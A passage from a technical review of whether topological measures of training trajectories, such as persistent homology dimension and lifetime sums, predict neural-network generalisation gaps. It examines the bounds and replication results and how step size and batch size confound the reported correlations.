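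Data dependence therefore has opposite effects on how much complexity matters in the two kinds of bound. In the mutual information version, when the trajectory depends strongly on the data, the mutual information term is much larger than the complexity term, so reducing complexity lowers the bound relatively little. In the stability version, a less stable algorithm has a larger $\beta_n$, so the same reduction in complexity lowers the bound by more.

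The logarithm still weakens the effect of the lifetime sum. With $\beta_n=1/n$ and a Lipschitz constant of 10, a tree of length 1 gives 0.34 and a tree of length 100 gives 0.39. Both are worse than the 0.28 from counting 5,000 iterates. The lifetime sum improves on the count only if the whole tree is shorter than about 0.015, which is an average of 0.000003 per edge. The paper's own numerical bounds use the count because this avoids estimating Lipschitz constants.

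The paper also tests whether complexity and stability interact as the product suggests. The researchers trained the vision transformer and GraphSAGE with various step sizes, batch sizes and training set sizes. For each training set size, they fitted a line to the lifetime sum as a function of the gap, and the line was steeper for larger training sets. They consider this strong support for the theorem, arguing that a smaller $\beta_n$ requires a larger complexity for the same gap.

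The theorem requires this only if the gap is larger than $4\beta_n^{1/3}$ (for $B=1$), which is the bound for a lifetime sum of zero. With the paper's estimates of $\beta_n$, this bound is between 0.16 and 0.33, while the gaps measured in the same settings are at most 0.128. The inequality would therefore hold even if all the iterates coincided, so it does not predict how the lifetime sum should change with the gap.

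## Do these measures track the gap in experiments?

The bounds are loose, and most contain a data-dependence term that nobody can compute for an ordinary training run. The case for trajectory geometry therefore rests largely on experiments that compare a measure, such as the persistent homology dimension, with the generalisation gap across many runs.

A positive result shows that the measure correlates with the gap. It is not evidence that the bound is true or that the measure explains the gap. A bound is true if its proof is correct and its assumptions hold, and an experiment could refute it only by finding a gap larger than its whole right side, including the data-dependence term. The measure can fail to correlate with the gap even when the bound is true, because the data-dependence term may make up the difference. It can also correlate with the gap for reasons unrelated to the bound. To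 show that the measure explains the gap, an experiment would have to change the geometry of the trajectory, keep other influences fixed, and find that the gap changes too.

### Rank correlation and confounding

Most of the studies report rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the runs. For Kendall's coefficient $\tau$, we take every pair of runs and check whether the run with the larger measure also has the larger gap. If $C$ pairs agree, $D$ disagree and there are no ties,

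$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Spearman's coefficient replaces each value with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Both coefficients are 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The runs usually come from a grid of step sizes (learning rates) and batch sizes. Both settings influence the gap. They also influence the distances between iterates, and therefore any measure computed from the iterates. The measure and the gap can then correlate even if neither affects the other, which is called confounding. The experiments with tail indices, Jacobian norms and the sharpness dimension have the same problem because they mostly varied the same two settings.

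The granulated Kendall coefficient, which Jiang and others introduced in 2019, is meant to reduce it. On a 6 by 6 grid, we compute $\tau$ for the six runs with a given batch size, then average over the six batch sizes to get a coefficient for the step size. Swapping the two settings gives a coefficient for the batch size, and $\Psi$ is the average of the two coefficients. However, one setting still varies within each group of six runs. If the gap always grew with the step size, a measure that merely recorded the step size would get a perfect step-size coefficient.

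Partial correlation removes the influence of a third variable $Z$ more directly. We predict both $X$ and $Y$ from $Z$ by linear regression and correlate the two sets of errors. With a single control variable, this gives

$$r_{XY\cdot Z}=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}.$$

### The first results for the persistent homology dimension

Birdal and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with batch sizes of 50 and 100 and a wide range of step sizes. Networks with a lower estimated dimension had higher test accuracy. They also trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD and two adaptive optimisers, RMSProp and Adam. For all three optimisers, the estimated dimension rose with the generalisation gap.

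For AlexNet trained with SGD on CIFAR-100, the Kendall coefficients between dimension and generalisation gap were 0.933 with batches of 64, 0.357 with batches of 100 and 0.733 with batches of 128. If there were no ties, the dimension ranked about 97%, 68% and 87% of the pairs correctly. Since the batch size was fixed each time, the step size was the obvious common cause of the changes in dimension and gap.

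The correlation is also hard to attribute to the theorem. In the plot for CIFAR-100 with batches of 100, the gap ranges from roughly 30 to 50 percentage points, while the estimated dimension stays between about 2.3 and 2.5. The bound contains the square root of the dimension plus 1, which grows by only 3% over that range. Most of the change in the gap must therefore come from something else, even if the dimension ranks the runs well by their gap.

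Birdal and colleagues also tried to lower the dimension during training by adding the estimated dimension of a sliding window of recent iterates to the loss, with weight 1. They trained LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with batches of 128. Over ten trials, the penalty raised test accuracy at every step size between 0.001 and 0.01, and raised it most where accuracy without the penalty was lowest. The increase was statistically significant at every step size except 0.01.

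This test intervenes on the measure, so it bears on explanation more directly than a correlation does. But the penalty may help for a reason other than lower dimension. The earlier iterates are stored and fixed, so the penalty can move only the latest weight vector. That vector belongs to a larger share of the large samples than of the small ones, so moving it closer to its neighbours usually shortens the large samples' trees by a greater proportion, which lowers the slope and the estimated dimension. The penalty therefore also slows the movement of the weights, which could help a badly converging run whatever its dimension. A penalty on the distance to recent iterates would be a useful comparison. Higher test accuracy also does not necessarily mean a smaller gap, because training accuracy can change too.

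### A larger grid and its replication

In 2023, Dupuis and colleagues compared the Euclidean and loss-based dimensions on 6 by 6 grids. They trained fully connected networks with 5 and 7 layers on California house prices and MNIST, using ten random seeds for each setting, and AlexNet on CIFAR-10. All runs used plain SGD with a constant step size. After each network converged, they recorded 5,000 more iterates. On AlexNet, Spearman's correlation with the gap was 0.93 for the loss-based dimension and 0.86 for the Euclidean one.

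Tan and colleagues repeated these experiments with the same grids and the same code for estimating the dimension. They also correlated the gap with the length of the final weight vector and with the ratio of step size to batch size. The table gives Spearman's coefficients, with the original value before the replicated one.

| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight length | Step size / batch size |
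|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, housing | 0.77, 0.71 | 0.87, 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.77, 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.62, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.89, 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.93, −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

Nine of the ten coefficients for the dimensions roughly agree. The exception is the coefficient for the loss-based dimension on AlexNet, which fell from 0.93 to −0.31. Several runs with large step sizes had very high dimensions and small gaps. Tan and colleagues could not explain why these runs appeared only in their experiments, but confirmed that all of the runs had reached 100% training accuracy. The estimator can produce very large values when late iterates resemble independent noise, so the high dimensions may be estimation errors. Dupuis and colleagues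 had already noticed weaker correlations at the largest step sizes and smallest batches, and suspected that those trajectories needed more points.

On all three classification tasks, the ratio of the two settings predicts the gap better than either dimension does. Tan and colleagues stress that the ratio isn't a measure of generalisation, since it is an input chosen before training starts. The length of the final weight vector has the strongest correlation with the gap on housing and nearly the strongest on classification, but the signs are opposite. High correlations are evidently easy to get on these grids, even for a quantity with no consistent relation to the gap across tasks.

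The AlexNet figures also show that we can learn little from a high correlation about what the dimension adds to the ratio as a predictor of the gap. The gap's correlation is 0.85 with the Euclidean dimension and −0.98 with the ratio. These two values only restrict the correlation between dimension and ratio to between about −0.94 and −0.73. The partial correlation of dimension and gap given the ratio would be 0.55 if that correlation were −0.80, about 0 if it were −0.87, and about −0.84 if it were −0.93.

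### Comparing runs with the same step size

For each batch size, Tan and colleagues computed partial correlations for the fully connected networks, controlling for step size. Each calculation used 60 runs, with ten seeds at each of six step sizes. They left AlexNet out of this analysis because it had only one seed. They used permutation tests to check whether each coefficient differed from zero.

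They then tested for conditional independence using the conditional mutual information between dimension $X$ and gap $Y$ given step size $Z$. This quantity is zero exactly when $X$ gives no information about $Y$ once $Z$ is known. To estimate how large it would be by chance, they shuffled the dimensions or the gaps among runs with the same step size. The next table counts the outcomes at the 5% level. Each row covers 12 tests, from two networks and six batch sizes, and the signs are those of the partial Spearman coefficients.

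| Data | Dimension | Significant, positive | Significant, negative | Not significant | Independence rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Euclidean | 1 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Housing | loss-based | 1 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| MNIST | Euclidean | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| MNIST | loss-based | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Step size could account for most of the correlations between the Euclidean dimension and the gap. More correlations remain significant for the loss-based dimension after controlling for step size, and Tan and colleagues suggest that it may be the better measure. But on the housing data, seven of its eight significant partial correlations are negative, meaning that a larger dimension went with a smaller gap, the opposite of what the theory suggests. The most extreme was −0.82, for the 7-layer network with batches of 200. The independence tests also show that dimension and gap are related on the housing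 data, but not in which direction.

On MNIST the two methods give conflicting results. For example, with the 7-layer network and batches of 166, the loss-based dimension had a partial correlation of 0.50 with the gap, but the independence test gave a p-value of 0.71. The regression behind the partial correlation removes only a straight-line effect of the step size, so a curved effect could remain. The independence test avoids this problem by shuffling among runs with the same step size, but this leaves only ten runs to compare at each step size, differing only in random seed, so the test can easily miss a real connection.

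Errors in the estimated dimension make a correlation with the generalisation gap harder to detect. In the block-by-block test by Tan and colleagues, the rank correlation between the first and last blocks was only 0.45 for the Euclidean dimension of the 5-layer MNIST network. If we treat this as the reliability of the estimate, a true correlation of 0.35 with the gap would appear as about 0.23. With 60 runs, a coefficient has to reach about 0.25 to be significant. The MNIST results are therefore evidence against a strong link at a fixed step size, but they could have missed a moderate one.

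Larger steps may reduce the generalisation gap by changing the geometry of the trajectory. The step size would then explain why dimension and gap are correlated, but the dimension would still be part of the explanation for the gap. We would expect dimension and gap to be related among runs with the same step size, but only if their true dimensions differed enough for the estimator to detect.

### Bad starting points and wider networks

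Changing the starting weights can also change the gap, even when the step size and batch size stay fixed. Tan and colleagues did this with adversarial initialisation, a method that Liu and others published in 2020. They first trained a network on the training images with random labels until it fitted them all. Then they restored the correct labels and continued training from those weights. The resulting network generalises worse than one trained from an ordinary random start. All runs used a step size of 0.01 and batches of 128, with 20 or 30 seeds per experiment.

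Among 5-layer fully connected networks trained on MNIST and 5-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the poorly initialised ones had larger generalisation gaps but lower Euclidean and loss-based dimensions. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, both dimensions were higher for the poorly initialised networks, as the theory suggests. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that would explain when the dimension tracks the gap.

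These failures are evidence against the dimension as a predictor of the gap, and confounding by the step size or batch size cannot explain them. But they don't contradict the bounds, which also include a data-dependence term. Although the random labels are independent of the correct ones, the network learns them on the actual training images, so the starting weights already contain information about the training set. This could increase the data-dependence term and allow a larger gap even if the dimension falls.

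Tan and colleagues also varied the width of the convolutional network, this time on CIFAR-100. As a network gets wider, its test accuracy can rise, fall and then rise again, a pattern known as double descent. They trained networks of each width for 250,000 updates with three seeds and found double descent in the test accuracy. The Euclidean dimension also showed double descent, so it did not track the gap, which changed steadily in one direction over the same range of widths. The loss-based dimension was unstable, varied a lot between seeds and did not track the gap either.

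Test accuracy and the gap can behave differently here because not all the networks fitted the training set. Among networks with 100% training accuracy, the accuracy gap equals the test error, so a measure that predicts test accuracy also predicts the gap. In narrower networks, training accuracy also varies. The Euclidean dimension may then reflect how well training has converged, and Tan and colleagues suggest such a connection.

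They offer two explanations for the failures. The assumptions of the theorems may not hold in practice, and it isn't clear which networks and settings satisfy them. Alternatively, the mutual information between the data and the trajectory may dominate the bound, so that changes in the dimension hardly affect it. They also point out that the step size directly affects the geometry of the recorded iterates, which would explain the confounding.

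Their study also has limits. To stay close to the theory, they used plain SGD with a constant step size and no batch normalisation, dropout or weight decay. They kept the narrow and somewhat unusual grids of the earlier work. They could run only a limited number of experiments because the loss-based dimension takes a lot of computation.

### Lifetime sums and magnitude on transformers

Andreeva and colleagues tested the lifetime sum and positive magnitude on larger networks. They used three vision transformers (ViT, CaiT and Swin) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two graph networks (GraphSAGE and GatedGCN) on handwritten digits converted to graphs. Each experiment started from a network with 100% training accuracy and trained it for 5,000 more updates at every point of a 6 by 6 grid, usually with Adam. They approximated the worst-case gap by subtracting the lowest test accuracy, measured every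 100 updates, from the final training accuracy.

The table compares the lifetime sum with the persistent homology dimension, both computed using the loss-based distance. Each cell lists the coefficient for the lifetime sum first, then the coefficient for the dimension.

| Network and data | Kendall, step size varies | Kendall, batch size varies | Kendall, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.67, −0.67 | 0.86, 0.61 |
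| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.70, 0.36 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.33, −0.19 | 0.78, 0.75 |
| CaiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.13, −0.13 | 0.54, 0.56 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.58, −0.57 | 0.86, 0.67 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.47, −0.47 | 0.62, 0.50 |
| GraphSAGE, digits | 0.67, −0.28 | 0.74, −0.26 | 0.77, −0.35 |
| GatedGCN, digits | 0.48, 0.15 | 0.97, 0.07 | 0.74, −0.06 |

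The lifetime sum did better over all runs in seven of the eight cases. Positive magnitude at scale $\sqrt n$ gave similar results on the transformers, for example 0.85 for ViT on CIFAR-10. On the graph networks, its coefficients were 0.59 for GraphSAGE and 0.84 for GatedGCN. Ordinary magnitude had higher coefficients on both, 0.79 and 0.88, although the theorem covers only positive magnitude. For ViT on CIFAR-10, switching from Adam to SGD or RMSProp changed the correlations of the new measures very little.

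Results with the Euclidean distance were less consistent. For ViT on CIFAR-10, the Euclidean lifetime sum had a batch-size coefficient of −0.31. For Swin on CIFAR-100, the same coefficient is 0.75 in the main results but 0.22 in the appendix. Andreeva and colleagues suspect that the random projections they used to save memory may have contributed to the poorer results on transformers.

In the transformer rows, the lifetime sum and the dimension always have nearly the same coefficient when the step size varies. When the batch size varies, their coefficients have opposite signs and, in five of six cases, almost the same magnitude. We would see this if both measures simply ranked the runs by step size in the same order and by batch size in opposite orders. The coefficients would then reflect only how the gap varies with step size and batch size. The other measures also fit this explanation.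 For ViT on CIFAR-100, 12 of the 18 combinations of measure and distance have a step-size coefficient of 0.77 or 0.78. The tables do not include coefficients for step size and batch size alone, which would test the explanation directly.

The experimental design makes such an ordering likely. All the runs for a given network start from the same well-trained weights. With Adam, the length of an update is roughly proportional to the step size, so larger steps spread the iterates further apart and lengthen the tree. They can also carry the network further from its good starting point, which lowers its worst test accuracy. The lifetime sum may correlate with the gap because both reflect how much the extra training disturbed the network. The sum would still be a useful warning, and its correct sign for both settings is an advantage over the dimension. The results for the graph networks are harder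 to explain this way because their coefficients differ much more between measures.

Andreeva and colleagues reply to Tan and colleagues, attributing the negative conclusions to the limited settings of earlier experiments. They say their own results decisively show that topological measures are robust proxies for generalisation. However, they don't repeat the partial correlations or the conditional-independence tests, and rely on granulated coefficients to deal with confounding. Their reply therefore supports the claim that the newer measures correlate with the gap on more modern networks, but doesn't settle whether they explain it. Their results for the older, loss-based dimension strengthen the criticism, since its correlation with the gap had the wrong sign in all six transformer settings when the batch size varied.

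### Diffusion models and varying amounts of data

Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, extended the theory to networks that generate data. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns examples into noise. The direction of each reverse step depends on a function called the score, which the network estimates. They split the network's error in estimating the score into three parts:

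$$\text{score error}=\text{training loss}+\text{sampling term}+\text{generalisation gap}.$$

The sampling term depends on how well the training examples represent the true distribution. Existing trajectory bounds apply to the generalisation gap, so the trajectory's topology could indicate how well the model generalises. A small gap would not guarantee a good model, because the training loss and the sampling term also affect its quality.

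The experiments used Adam and SGLD, a version of SGD with added Gaussian noise, at various step sizes and batch sizes. With Adam, step size and batch size both clearly affected the quality of the generated data on a mixture of Gaussian distributions, MNIST and a set of butterfly images. This supports the argument that a theory of diffusion models should account for the training algorithm. Because both settings affect quality, they could confound any correlation between trajectory topology and quality across such runs, so the correlation needs the same checks as in classification.

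*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* added training set size to the grid. The researchers trained their vision transformer and GraphSAGE using Adam with four step sizes, four batch sizes and five training set sizes. They sampled 1,500 iterates from each run of 5,000 updates and computed the Euclidean lifetime sum of those iterates. They estimated the worst-case gap more directly than earlier studies had, by evaluating training and test risk at every update and taking the largest difference.

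They report a separate Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation of the values, for each training set size. The correlation was lower for larger training sets, especially with GraphSAGE. They suggest this may be because training has more difficulty reaching a local minimum with more examples. Grouping the runs by training set size prevents size from creating the correlation, but step size and batch size still vary within each group, and the main experiments do not control for them with partial correlations or conditional-independence tests.

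In the same work, the researchers also say that smaller estimates of the stability parameter $\beta_n$ go with smaller gaps. This is true across the two step sizes they used for each network, as both quantities were higher with the larger step size. But in the four comparisons between batch sizes of 64 and 128 at a fixed step size, the estimate and the gap changed in the same direction twice and in opposite directions twice.
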